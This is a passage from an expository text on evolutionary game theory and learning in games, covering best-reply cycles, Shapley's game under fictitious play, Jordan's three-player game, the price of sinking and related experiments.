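$$\frac{\bigl[n(n-1)\cdots(n-\ell+1)\bigr]^2}{\ell}$$

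ways. Dividing by $\ell$ avoids counting the same cycle again from a different starting point. The cycle exists only if $2\ell$ best replies all fall in the right places, and each does so with probability $1/n$. Multiplying the number of possible cycles by $n^{-2\ell}$ gives the expected number, which approaches $1/\ell$ as $n$ grows. A pure equilibrium is the case $\ell = 1$, so a large random game has one pure equilibrium on average.

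Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, show that the number of cycles of a given length approaches a Poisson distribution as the game grows. A large random game has at least one cycle in which each player uses $\ell$ actions with probability of about $1 - e^{-1/\ell}$. This probability is 63% for pure equilibria ($\ell = 1$), 39% for four-profile cycles like the one in Saran and Serrano's game ($\ell = 2$), and 15% for twelve-step cycles like Young's ($\ell = 6$).

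The expected number of cycles, including pure equilibria, grows like $\frac12 \ln n$, so multiplying the number of actions by 100 adds only about 2.3 cycles. The longest cycle has a length of order $\sqrt n$, so almost every very large game has a cycle that is not an equilibrium. Since 63% of these games also have a pure equilibrium, the share with both tends to 63%.

These numbers change if the players' payoffs are related. Cycles are more common when the players' interests conflict. Pangallo and colleagues found that with ten actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no best-reply cycle. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, Karelas and colleagues found the same limits for cycles as with independent payoffs, but pure equilibria almost disappear as the number of actions grows. If both players always receive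 the same payoff, there are no cycles.

Even a little common interest can make traps unlikely in large games. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for games in which the two players' payoffs in each cell are equal with probability $p$ and independent otherwise. For any fixed $p$ above zero, the probability that best replies lead to a pure equilibrium approaches one as the number of actions grows.

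Because the number of cycles alone does not show how often play ends in one, Pangallo and colleagues estimate that chance as $C/(C+n_1)$, where $C$ is the number of actions per player that belong to cycles and $n_1$ is the number of pure equilibria. In Saran and Serrano's game, this gives 2/3, close to the actual 65% from a random starting profile. For random games with 30 actions, the average is 70%.

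Pangallo and colleagues also tested whether this estimate predicts how players behave under more complicated learning rules. They generated 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and simulated six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game. The rules included fictitious play, reinforcement learning (in which players repeat actions that have given high payoffs), and a rule in which players try to anticipate their opponent's learning. When the researchers grouped the games by their cycles and equilibria, the estimate explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge.

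Fictitious play converged more often than the estimate predicts, because it often found mixed equilibria. When the learning rules failed to converge, play usually did not follow the best-reply cycle closely and was often chaotic. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that cycles are a sign of a more complicated payoff structure that makes equilibrium harder to learn.

They also acknowledge that real games are not drawn at random. People design the rules of auctions and markets, and the resulting games may have fewer cycles than a random game of the same size. They argue that if so, someone needs to explain why.

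All these counts assume that players choose best replies to the opponent's last action. They do not measure how many cycles would survive as curb sets if players remembered more, and they do not apply to players who accept any better reply. As the section on the stag hunt explained, such players can nearly always reach a pure equilibrium in large two-player games that have one. So although best-reply cycles are common in large games, traps like the five-profile one, which hold even these players, are rare.

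## Shapley's game: a trapped cycle that never averages out to the equilibrium

In matching pennies, fictitious play never stops moving, but its averages approach the mixed equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that this can fail once each player has three actions. With its columns reordered, his simplest example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a draw pays as little as a loss:

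| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Paper** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Scissors** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose one player revises at a time and moves only for a strict gain. The loser then switches to the action that beats the winner's, and play follows this cycle (the row player's action comes first):

(Rock, Scissors) → (Rock, Paper) → (Scissors, Paper) → (Scissors, Rock) → (Paper, Rock) → (Paper, Scissors) → (Rock, Scissors)

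At each of these six profiles, the winner cannot gain by switching and the loser has only one better reply, so play never leaves the cycle. At a draw, either player can gain by switching to a win, which takes play into the cycle. The six profiles are therefore the only recurrent class.

This depends on the revision rule. If both players always revise at once, a draw leads to another draw, and (Rock, Rock) → (Paper, Paper) → (Scissors, Scissors) becomes a second trap in which nobody ever wins. If players may also switch between actions with equal payoffs, a loser may move to a draw, and the recurrent class grows to all nine profiles. Shapley's general version prevents this move by making a draw pay less than a loss.

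In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. To see why, suppose the row player sometimes chooses Rock. Rock must then be a best reply, so the column player must choose Scissors at least as often as any other action. Scissors must then also be a best reply, so the row player must choose Paper at least as often as any other action. Repeating this argument shows that each player chooses every action at least as often as the others, so all three are equally likely.

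In equilibrium each player wins a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 1/3. On the cycle one player always wins, so the two payoffs add up to 1, the highest total possible in the game. The cycle's average payoffs are therefore Pareto-efficient. If both players revise equally often, each averages 1/2, more than in equilibrium.

The cycle remains efficient if one player revises more often, but the other may then do worse than in equilibrium. A player's average payoff on the cycle equals her share of the chances to revise, because a player who revises often ends her losses sooner. For example, a player who gets a quarter of the chances averages 1/4.

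### Why the runs of fictitious play grow

In fictitious play of this game, each player chooses the action that beats the opponent's most common past action, because that is the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. The path is again easiest to follow in continuous time. Suppose the record begins with two units of time in which the row player chose only Paper, while the column player chose Rock for one unit and Scissors for the other.

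1. The column player chooses Scissors, which beats Paper. This makes Scissors her own most common action, so the row player chooses Rock. After 2 units, the row player has chosen Rock as often as Paper, and the column player switches to Paper.
2. The row player now loses, but she keeps choosing Rock because Scissors is still the column player's most common action. After 3 units Paper has drawn level with it, and she switches to Scissors.
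3. Now the column player loses. She keeps choosing Paper until the row player has chosen Scissors as often as Rock, which takes 5 units.

Play continues around the six-profile cycle, staying longer at each profile than at the one before.

| Profile | First lap | Second lap | Third lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Rock, Scissors) | 2 | 22 | 217 |
| (Rock, Paper) | 3 | 32 | 318 |
| (Scissors, Paper) | 5 | 47 | 466 |
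| (Scissors, Rock) | 7 | 69 | 683 |
| (Paper, Rock) | 10 | 101 | 1,001 |
| (Paper, Scissors) | 15 | 148 | 1,467 |

From the fourth run on, each run is as long as the previous run plus the run two before that. The fourth run lasts 7 units, the sum of the third run (5) and the first (2). By the end of the second run, the column player has chosen Paper and Scissors for 3 units each and Rock for 1, so Rock is 2 units behind. During the third run she plays Paper for 5 more units, which puts Rock 7 units behind Paper. She then switches to Rock, but the row player keeps responding to Paper until Rock catches up, which takes 7 units.

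The ratio between the lengths of successive runs approaches $\theta \approx 1.466$, the real solution of $\theta^3 = \theta^2 + 1$. Each lap therefore eventually takes about $\theta^6 \approx 9.9$ times as long as the one before, a limit that Shapley calculated.

In matching pennies the laps were all equally long, but in Shapley's game the latest lap always makes up about 90% of the record. The row player's share of Paper is 61.4% after the first lap, 59.6% after the second and 59.5% after the third. Within each lap it falls to about 13% before she returns to Paper. Every action's share keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% and never settles at the equilibrium share of 1/3.

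In the long run, the two players' frequencies trace a six-sided figure around the equilibrium, with a corner at each switch. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) named such figures Shapley polygons.

Both players still do better than in equilibrium. Each player's average payoff ends up swinging between 0.41 and 0.59, and the two averages always add up to 1. The players also get what they expect, because a player's expected payoff is the share of rounds so far in which her opponent played their most common action, and the opponent plays that action exactly when she wins. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, players using fictitious play could expect 2/3 and receive nothing.

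Shapley's proof covers a whole class of payoffs. Suppose a win pays $a$, a loss $b$ and a draw $c$, with $a > b > c$. While the row player wins with Rock against Scissors, Rock gains $a - c$ per round on her next action, Scissors. After the column player switches to Paper, Scissors recovers only $a - b$ per round. The second run must therefore be at least

$$\frac{a-c}{a-b}$$

times as long as the first, and the same holds for every later pair of runs. This factor is greater than 1, so the runs grow at least exponentially. With the payoffs in the table, $b = c$ and the factor is exactly 1, which is why that case needs the finer calculation above. Shapley notes that the result does not depend on how players break ties, and that it also holds, with minor changes to the proof, if they move alternately.

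Shapley suggested that fictitious play can fail only in games that combine coordination with competition. His example is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, plus a penalty of 1/2 to each player for drawing. The ordinary game is pure conflict, while the players' interests in the penalty part are identical. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) separates the game into a potential part and a "harmonic" part, which represents the conflict, and notes that fictitious play converges on either part alone. In simulations that mixed the two parts, play fluctuated for 10,000 rounds with no sign of converging.

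### Why four-step cycles are different

In a cycle of four profiles, each player uses two actions and has only one gap to close, the difference in accumulated payoff between them. Biggar and Papadimitriou work out what happens to the gaps over a lap. Let $g_1, \dots, g_4$ be the gains from the four moves, and suppose the column player moves first. If her next action starts $x$ behind, the four runs last

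$$T_1 = \frac{x}{g_1}, \qquad T_2 = \frac{g_4 T_1}{g_2}, \qquad T_3 = \frac{g_1 T_2}{g_3}, \qquad T_4 = \frac{g_2 T_3}{g_4}.$$

At the end of the lap, the column player's gap is $g_3 T_4$. Substituting backwards gives $g_3 T_4 = g_1 T_1 = x$, so the next lap takes the same time. Each new lap is therefore a smaller share of the record, and the averages converge.

With three actions, an action can fall behind in one run and further behind in a later one before the player returns to it, as Rock did in Shapley's game. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Krishna and Sjöström, 1995), which has the same title as the 2022 paper, proves that this nearly always prevents convergence. For almost all payoffs and starting points, continuous-time fictitious play that repeats a fixed cycle cannot converge to an equilibrium in which each player mixes more than two actions.

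The proof collects the run lengths of lap $r$ in a vector $n(r)$ and shows that

$$n(r+1) = F\,n(r)$$

for a fixed matrix $F$. Whether the runs grow depends on the eigenvalues of $F$, the factors by which it stretches vectors in particular directions. Take a cycle in which the players alternate moves and each uses $k$ actions once per lap. One eigenvalue is 0 and two are 1, which leaves $2k - 3$ others. The product of all the non-zero eigenvalues is 1.

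- If $k = 2$, only one eigenvalue is left, and it must also be 1. The runs do not grow exponentially.
- If $k \ge 3$, an odd number of at least three is left. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, so at least one of these is real. For almost all payoffs none of them is 1, and the real ones cannot all be −1, because the product would then be negative. Some eigenvalue therefore has a size other than 1. Since the product is 1, at least one has a size greater than 1, and the runs grow exponentially.

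In Shapley's game the three remaining eigenvalues are 9.9 and a complex pair of size 0.32.

Krishna and Sjöström also give an exception. In rock-paper-scissors with 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and at least 1 for a win, two players who start with identical records always choose the same action, and their frequencies converge to the equilibrium. The same happens in Shapley's game if the players also break ties in the same way. They then draw every round and get 0, although their frequencies approach an equilibrium that pays each of them 1/3. Both players do far worse on this path than on the cycle that never converges.

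### Which cycles are stable

Shapley's argument concerns one family of games. In their 2026 paper on limit cycles, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test for whether any repeated sequence of profiles is stable, with any number of players. They call a sequence stable if fictitious play follows it from a whole region of starting points and all those paths approach the same limiting frequencies.

They describe the state by a vector $w$, which lists the total payoff that each action of each player would have earned so far. While play stays at a profile $p$, the vector grows at a constant rate $u(p)$, the list of what each action would earn against the others' actions in $p$. Suppose the next move takes a player from action $s$ to action $s'$ and gains her $g$. She makes it when $s'$ has caught up, after a time $\tau$, and the vector has then become

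$$w' = w + \tau\,u(p), \qquad \tau = \frac{w_s - w_{s'}}{g}.$$

Since $\tau$ is proportional to a difference between two entries of $w$, the whole step multiplies $w$ by a matrix. The product of the matrices for all the moves is the matrix for the lap. The sequence is stable if this matrix has one real eigenvalue greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if a path starting from the corresponding eigenvector follows the sequence and spends positive time at every profile. For the cycle in Shapley's game, this eigenvalue is about 9.9.

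The matrix for a lap has one row per action, however long the sequence is, while Krishna and Sjöström's matrix grows with the length of the cycle. A computer can therefore quickly test whether a given sequence is stable. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how hard it is to find one. They conjecture that in two-player games the players always alternate moves on a stable cycle.

Their second theorem is that the same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, in which an action's probability grows faster the more its payoff exceeds the player's average. The proof compares how the two dynamics depend on each action's accumulated payoff $w_s$. A best-responding player plays the action with the highest $w_s$, while a replicator player plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{w_s}$. If the highest $w_s$ is far above the rest, the two rules give almost the same probabilities.

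The replicator player and the best-responding player differ noticeably only around a switch, when the total payoffs of two actions are close. These differences nearly cancel, because the replicator player starts using the new action a little early and gives up the old one a little late. On a stable cycle the totals grow with every lap, so the two paths get closer. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer had already found that the time averages of the replicator approach the Shapley polygon in Shapley's game and two others.

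The third theorem depends only on the preference graph. If a cycle of more than four profiles is a sink equilibrium, it is stable and is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, so all nearby paths approach the edges that join its profiles.

1. Fictitious play switches only along arrows of the preference graph. No arrow leaves the cycle, so play that starts on it stays on it.
2. The length of each run has a lower limit that depends on an earlier run and on the gains from the two moves. When these limits are multiplied around the cycle, the gains cancel, as they do in a four-profile cycle. But a longer cycle always leaves something over, because some action falls further behind while it waits. The runs therefore grow without limit.
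3. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices that map a cone of vectors into itself, then implies that one growing direction dominates all others. All paths on the cycle approach the same polygon.
4. By the second theorem, the cycle is also stable under the replicator. A separate check covers starting points at which some actions have probability zero.

If a four-profile cycle is a sink equilibrium, the attractor is instead the whole two-by-two block of mixed strategies. Inside the block, the replicator circles the equilibrium on one of infinitely many closed paths, and its starting point determines which one.

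Biggar and Papadimitriou's third theorem does not apply to the table of zeros and ones, because they draw arrows in both directions at ties, and a loser who moves to a draw gets the same payoff. The theorem applies if a draw gives a slightly lower payoff than a loss. The exact payoffs then affect the shape of the polygon but not whether the cycle attracts play.

### Rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory

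If people also cycle, the equilibrium may be the wrong prediction even for their average behaviour. In 2009 Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins proposed an alternative, the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP. It comes from the best-response dynamics, in which the population's mix of actions moves steadily towards the current best reply. These dynamics follow the same path as fictitious play but on a different time scale, so every lap of the polygon takes equally long and has a well-defined average.

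In Shapley's game, this average gives each action a share of 1/3 by symmetry, as the equilibrium does. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins therefore used less symmetric payoffs in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013). The table shows what a player earned against each action in two of their games.

| | Unstable game: against Rock, Paper, Scissors | Stable game: against Rock, Paper, Scissors |
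|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 60, 0, 66 | 36, 24, 66 |
| **Paper** | 72, 60, 30 | 96, 36, 30 |
| **Scissors** | 0, 72, 60 | 24, 96, 36 |

Both games have the same equilibrium, with probabilities of 0.25 for Rock, 0.25 for Paper and 0.5 for Scissors, and an expected payoff of 48. But in the unstable game the payoff for a draw is nearly as high as for a win, while in the stable game it is only slightly higher than for a loss.

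This is consistent with Shapley's example, in which bad draws cause the instability. His two players have separate records, so they can chase each other around the six profiles without drawing. In these experiments, everyone belonged to one population and responded to the same average, much like Krishna and Sjöström's players with identical records. Good draws then encourage people to choose the same action, which makes the swings larger.

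Each of the 11 sessions had eight students, who played 25 periods of three minutes. Every player earned a payoff against the average mix of the population, and a coloured map on the screen showed how much each possible mix would currently earn. The researchers varied how players could change their choices:

- **Continuous, instant:** players chose any mix at any time, and it took effect at once.
- **Continuous, slow:** a player's mix moved gradually towards her chosen target, taking ten seconds to go from one pure action to another.
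- **Discrete, mixed:** players chose a mix once every nine seconds.
- **Discrete, pure:** players chose a single action once every nine seconds.

They also ran a second unstable game that reversed the order of the best replies, but only under slow adjustment. Six sessions used each of the nine combinations of game and adjustment rule.

The population cycled, most clearly under slow adjustment, and moved in the predicted direction in both unstable games. The cycles were smaller than the Shapley polygon in every treatment. In the stable game, best-response dynamics predict that cycles die out. In the continuous treatments of that game, the cycles shrank but didn't disappear, and the population stayed about 0.1 from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues show that this can happen if people choose best replies imprecisely and adjust in large steps.

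The next table compares average behaviour in the first unstable game with the two predictions. The last column gives average payoffs in the stable game.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff | Payoff, stable game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 48 | 48 |
| **TASP** | 0.242 | 0.310 | 0.449 | 51.1 | – |
| Continuous, instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.8 | 47.6 |
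| Continuous, slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.1 | 48.0 |
| Discrete, mixed | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Discrete, pure | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.7 | 47.6 |

The TASP did better than the equilibrium overall. Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium shares in all five unstable treatments, including the reversed game, and rejected the TASP shares in two. The TASP also correctly predicted that people would choose Paper more often than Rock in the first unstable game, and Rock more often than Paper in the reversed one. With slow adjustment in the first game, however, the average shares were closer to the equilibrium than to the TASP. This is a problem for the theory, because slow adjustment comes closest to its assumptions.

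Payoffs in the unstable games were always significantly above 48 and were higher than in the stable game under all four adjustment rules. But they were closer to the TASP's 51.1 than to 48 in only three of the five treatments, although the paper reports four.

As in Shapley's game, the cycle paid people more than the equilibrium would have. But the cycle was not efficient this time, because each person in the unstable game would have earned 60 if everyone had chosen the same action.

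## Jordan's three-player game: how much better or worse than equilibrium a trapped cycle can pay

In Shapley's game, the two players' payoffs add up to 1 on the trapped cycle and to 2/3 in equilibrium. With three players, two actions each are enough to produce a similar cycle, and its payoff advantage over the equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. In other games, a trapped cycle gives the players far less than the equilibrium does.

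The three-player game comes from James Jordan's *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (1993). Each player shows heads (H) or tails (T). Player 2 wants to match player 1, player 3 wants to match player 2, and player 1 wants to differ from player 3. Swapping the names of player 2's actions gives an equivalent game in which each player gets 1 if she differs from the player before her and 0 otherwise, where player 3 comes before player 1.

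All three cannot succeed at once. If player 2 differs from player 1 and player 3 differs from player 2, then players 1 and 3 show the same side. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. At HHH and TTT everyone fails, and anyone gains by switching. At each of the other six profiles exactly one player fails, and her switch makes the next player fail:

HHT → HTT → HTH → TTH → THH → THT → HHT

No player ever faces a tie, so this cycle is the only sink equilibrium whichever arrows one draws. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that this is the smallest game whose sink equilibrium is a cycle of more than four profiles. If all three players revised their actions simultaneously, HHH and TTT would form a second trap, in which every player always gets zero.

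### Raising one payoff

Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (2011), studied a version in which one way of differing pays $M \ge 1$. Biggar and Papadimitriou point out that it is Jordan's game, apparently rediscovered. Each player's payoff is:

| | Player before her shows H | Player before her shows T |
|---|---|---|
| **She shows H** | 0 | 1 |
| **She shows T** | $M$ | 0 |

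The better replies, and therefore the cycle, are the same for every $M$. At each profile in the cycle, one player gets $M$, one gets 1 and one gets 0. The total, $M+1$, is the highest in the game.

In equilibrium all three players must mix. If one of them played a pure action, the next would choose the opposite, and so on around the ring, until the first player wanted to switch. Each player must therefore make the next one indifferent. If a player shows heads with probability $p$, the next player's expected payoff is $1-p$ from heads and $Mp$ from tails. Setting these equal gives $p = 1/(M+1)$. Each player's expected payoff is then $M/(M+1)$.

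| | $M = 1$ | $M = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Equilibrium probability that all three show the same side | 25% | 73% |
| Total payoff in equilibrium | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Total payoff on the cycle | 2 | 10 |
| Cycle total divided by equilibrium total | 1.33 | 3.70 |

The ratio in the last row is

$$\frac{M+1}{3M/(M+1)} = \frac{(M+1)^2}{3M},$$

which has no upper bound. Showing tails against heads becomes more rewarding as $M$ grows, so players must show heads less often to keep the next player indifferent. Most of the time they then all show tails and get nothing. Since each player is indifferent, her expected payoff also equals what she would get by always showing heads, which is never more than 1. The equilibrium total therefore stays below 3, while on the cycle somebody always receives $M$.

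If the players revise equally often, each averages a payoff of $(M+1)/3$ on the cycle, or 3.33 when $M = 9$, compared with 0.9 in equilibrium. As in Shapley's game, a slow player can do worse than in equilibrium. A player who revises a tenth as often as each of the others averages 0.83.

Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether the high total depends on players who react only to the last profile. They therefore studied the replicator dynamic, in which player $i$'s probability of heads, $x_i$, changes at the rate

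$$\dot x_i = x_i(1-x_i)\bigl(1-(M+1)x_{i-1}\bigr).$$

They prove that if $M \ge 7$ and all three players start by mixing, play approaches the six-profile cycle and the total payoff approaches $M+1$. The only exception is when all three start with the same probability of heads, in which case play approaches the equilibrium.

The proof follows the product $V = \prod_i x_i^M(1-x_i)$, which is zero only if some player has stopped mixing. If $W$ is the current total payoff and $W^*$ the equilibrium total, then

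$$\dot V = (M+1)\,V\,(W^* - W).$$

So $V$ shrinks whenever the players do better than in equilibrium. When they do worse, a separate argument shows that $W$ rises above $W^*$ and stays above it. $V$ therefore tends to zero, and further steps show that play goes around the six profiles. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer had already proved convergence for $M = 1$. For every $M$, the theorem on sink equilibria in the previous section implies that the cycle attracts nearby play.

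### The price of anarchy and the price of sinking

Computer scientists compare the outcomes of a game with the best possible one by choosing a measure of social value, often the sum of the payoffs. The price of anarchy is the highest possible social value divided by the value of the worst Nash equilibrium. Goemans and colleagues introduced a counterpart for sink equilibria, the price of sinking. If $\gamma(s)$ is the social value of profile $s$ and $\pi_Q(s)$ is the long-run share of time that play in sink $Q$ spends there, then

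$$\text{price of sinking} = \frac{\max_s \gamma(s)}{\min_Q \sum_{s \in Q} \pi_Q(s)\,\gamma(s)}.$$

They assume that in each round a random player chooses a best reply. For costs, the ratio is inverted, so that 1 is always the best result. In Jordan's game with $M = 9$, the price of anarchy is 3.7 and the price of sinking is 1.

Goemans and colleagues also give a game in which the sink is far worse than any equilibrium. Each of $n$ players either behaves responsibly, for a payoff of 1, or chooses an irresponsible action numbered from 1 to $n$. One irresponsible player wins 2, and the other irresponsible players get nothing. If $k$ players are irresponsible, the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by $k$ determines the winner.

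A player who knows the others' choices can always pick a number that wins, so her best reply is always irresponsible. Once everyone has revised, nobody behaves responsibly again. The total payoff in this sink is 2. The best total is $n+1$, which the players reach if exactly one of them is irresponsible, so the price of sinking is $(n+1)/2$.

In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's expected payoff is at least 1, because she could get 1 by behaving responsibly. The price of anarchy is therefore at most $(n+1)/n$. With 100 players, the price of sinking is 50.5 and the price of anarchy is at most 1.01. Reducing the prize from 2 to just above 1 brings the price of sinking close to $n$.

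The example belongs to a class called valid-utility games, which includes models of auctions and of where firms place their facilities. Mirrokni (2005), in *Approximation Algorithms for Distributed and Selfish Agents*, sets out the bounds for this class when extra activity never lowers social value. The games meet three conditions:

- Each additional activity adds less to social value the more activity there already is.
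- Each player's payoff is at least what her participation adds to social value.
- The payoffs never add up to more than the social value.

The price of anarchy in these games is at most 2, however many players there are. The price of sinking can be almost $n$, but is never more than $n+1$.

The irresponsible sink depends on players who react only to the last profile. In the sink, each player is the latest to revise, and so wins the prize, in only one round out of $n$, which gives her an average of $2/n$. With more than two players, a player who looked back over many rounds would see that responsible behaviour pays more.

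*Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) shows that a standard method of bounding the price of anarchy does not extend to sinks. The method, called smoothness, uses the fact that no player at an equilibrium gains by switching alone to her part of the best profile, whereas in a cycle a player may well gain from such a switch. For every bound the method can give, short of guaranteeing the optimum, the paper constructs a two-player game that meets the bound but whose only sink has a social value of zero. Longer memories would also let the players escape this cycle, since both lose on average in it and each has an action that would give her a payoff of 0 there.

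Konda and colleagues do obtain guarantees when every player's payoff stays close to the common objective. In one example, $n$ radios choose between two channels to avoid interfering with one another. Each radio's estimates of the interference lie between $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ times the true values, where $\alpha \le 1$. Every sink then avoids at least

$$\frac{1}{3\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)n}$$

as much interference as the best assignment does. With ten radios, this is a third if the estimates are exact and 27% if $\alpha = 0.95$.

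Road traffic is another case in which sinks cannot be arbitrarily bad. Suppose players send different amounts of traffic through a network, and the delay on each road is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the traffic on it. Goemans and colleagues prove that the price of sinking is at most of order $2^{2d}d^{2d+3}$ for any number of players. The bound holds because a player who switches to reduce her own delay can raise the total delay by at most $d$ times her previous delay.

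In their example, two players send one and two units of traffic and choose among four routes. The game has no pure equilibrium, and best replies cycle through four profiles with total delays of 167, 196, 196 and 169. The average is 182 and the lowest possible total is 167, so the price of sinking is only 1.09.

### Finding the sinks of a large game

Calculating the price of sinking requires finding the sinks. A computer can do this quickly by following the arrows if it has the full payoff table. But a game with 50 players and two actions each has about $10^{15}$ profiles, so researchers describe large games compactly, for example by listing roads and their delays.

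Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria*, show that it is then PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given profile belongs to a sink, which means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size. The result covers traffic games of the kind just described, valid-utility games and several other classes. Deciding whether a game has any sink other than a pure equilibrium is equally hard. Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou had earlier proved that deciding membership in a sink is hard in a model of internet routing.

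The proof for traffic games constructs a game that simulates a computer. Some players' actions represent its memory, and others' represent its current position and internal state. Each round of improving moves carries out one step of the program, and a chosen profile lies in a sink if and only if the program runs forever. An efficient test for sinks could therefore also be used to determine efficiently whether any program with limited memory ever stops. Even estimating the long-run probability of a given profile is hard, because it requires at least determining whether that probability is zero.

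In some valid-utility games, every path of best replies from certain profiles to a sink is exponentially long. But players can reach good outcomes long before they reach a sink. In traffic games with linear delays, Goemans and colleagues show that a polynomial number of random best replies brings the expected total delay within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

### When learning pays at least the equilibrium total

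Czechowski and Piliouras (2023), in *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning*, give conditions under which learning cannot do worse than the worst equilibrium. Their players use regularised learning. Each keeps a running score $y_i$ of what each of her actions would have earned so far, and chooses the mixed strategy

$$x_i = \arg\max_x \bigl\{\langle y_i, x\rangle - h_i(x)\bigr\}.$$

The first term is the average score of the actions she mixes. The second, the regulariser, is a penalty that stops her from putting all her weight on the highest-scoring action. One choice of $h_i$ gives the replicator dynamic.

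The theorem applies if:

- every player has two actions;
- the players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends only on her own action and that of the player before her;
- each player's four possible payoffs are different;
- which action she would like the player before her to choose depends on her own action.

The long-run average total payoff is then at least the total in the worst Nash equilibrium, even if play never converges.

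The proof uses regret, the amount by which a player's average payoff falls short of what her best single action would have earned. Under regularised learning in continuous time, regret shrinks to zero. A player with zero regret averages at least her max-min payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. If a player has an action that is always best, play converges to the only equilibrium. Otherwise, the game has an equilibrium in which every player gets exactly her max-min payoff, so the learners average at least as much as they would in that equilibrium.

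Czechowski and Piliouras apply the theorem to Jordan's game, although two of each player's payoffs in that game are 0. The equation for $V$ gives the same result directly. $V$ cannot grow without limit, so $W$ cannot average less than $W^*$ in the long run. The regret argument also shows that each player averages at least $M/(M+1)$, so no player does worse than in equilibrium, whereas the slow player in the random process does.

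They also extend the game to any odd number of players $N$. The players' total payoff is $NM/(M+1)$ at equilibrium and $(M+1)(N-1)/2$ on the cycle that play approaches in their simulations. With five players and $M = 3$, these totals are 3.75 and 8.

The guarantee depends on the learning rule as well as the game. The battle of the sexes is a ring of two players with the same pattern of payoffs, yet simultaneous best replies can leave both players with nothing forever. A high total payoff for the players is also not always good for outsiders. *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* (Ligett and Piliouras, 2011) discusses a standard model of price competition in which firms make no profit in any equilibrium. Firms that use no-regret learning can make substantial profits at their customers' expense.

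### People who beat the equilibrium

Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, tested whether people can do better than the only Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. They used a version of Shapley's game, based on one that Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed in 1978, with 200 for a win, 100 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Players average 150 on the six-cell cycle, compared with 100 in the Nash equilibrium, where they draw in a third of all rounds. Spending a sixth of the time in each cell of the cycle is a correlated equilibrium, and the researchers asked whether people would find it without a referee.

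This part of the experiment had 138 participants in 12 online sessions. Each played eight paid games of 50 rounds, keeping the same partner throughout a game and getting a new random partner for the next. To help players compare their actions, bars on the screen showed what each action had earned on average in half of the sessions. In the other half, the bars showed what each action would have earned in the past rounds when the player chose her current action. With low information, players saw neither the payoff table nor their partner's choices. With high information, they saw their own payoffs in the table and their partner's past choices and payoffs.

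The results cover the last 30 rounds of each game. The average payoffs follow from the share of draws.

| Bars showed | Information | People | Share of draws | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | Low | 50 | 21% | about 118 |
| Actual earnings | High | 24 | 22% | about 117 |
| Hypothetical earnings | Low | 42 | 15% | about 127 |
| Hypothetical earnings | High | 22 | 16% | about 126 |
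| *Equilibrium* | | | 33% | 100 |
| *Six-cell cycle* | | | 0% | 150 |

In all four treatments, people drew less often and earned more than in equilibrium. They did best when the bars showed hypothetical earnings, which regret matching is based on. Between 20% and 43% of pairs had average payoffs that some correlated equilibrium could produce. Friedman and colleagues would expect 11% if payoffs were spread evenly over the possible range.

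People drew more often than the learning model predicts. When Friedman and colleagues simulated players who responded to regret the way their low-information subjects had, draws almost disappeared. The frequencies also do not show whether pairs went around the six cells in order.

Evidence from three-player games is less favourable to cycles. In *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994) had people play a three-person version of matching pennies. Its only equilibrium is mixed and unstable under a simple model of learning. Yet Mukherji and colleagues reported in 2000 that they could not reject the hypothesis that players who knew all the payoffs and saw every move played the equilibrium.

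## The prisoner's dilemma: trapped outcomes that are efficient and trapped outcomes that are not

In Jordan's game, players trapped in a cycle earn more than they would in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can do better than the equilibrium by staying at a single profile, if their learning rule never leads them to try anything else. Each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). These payoffs come from *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025):

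| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

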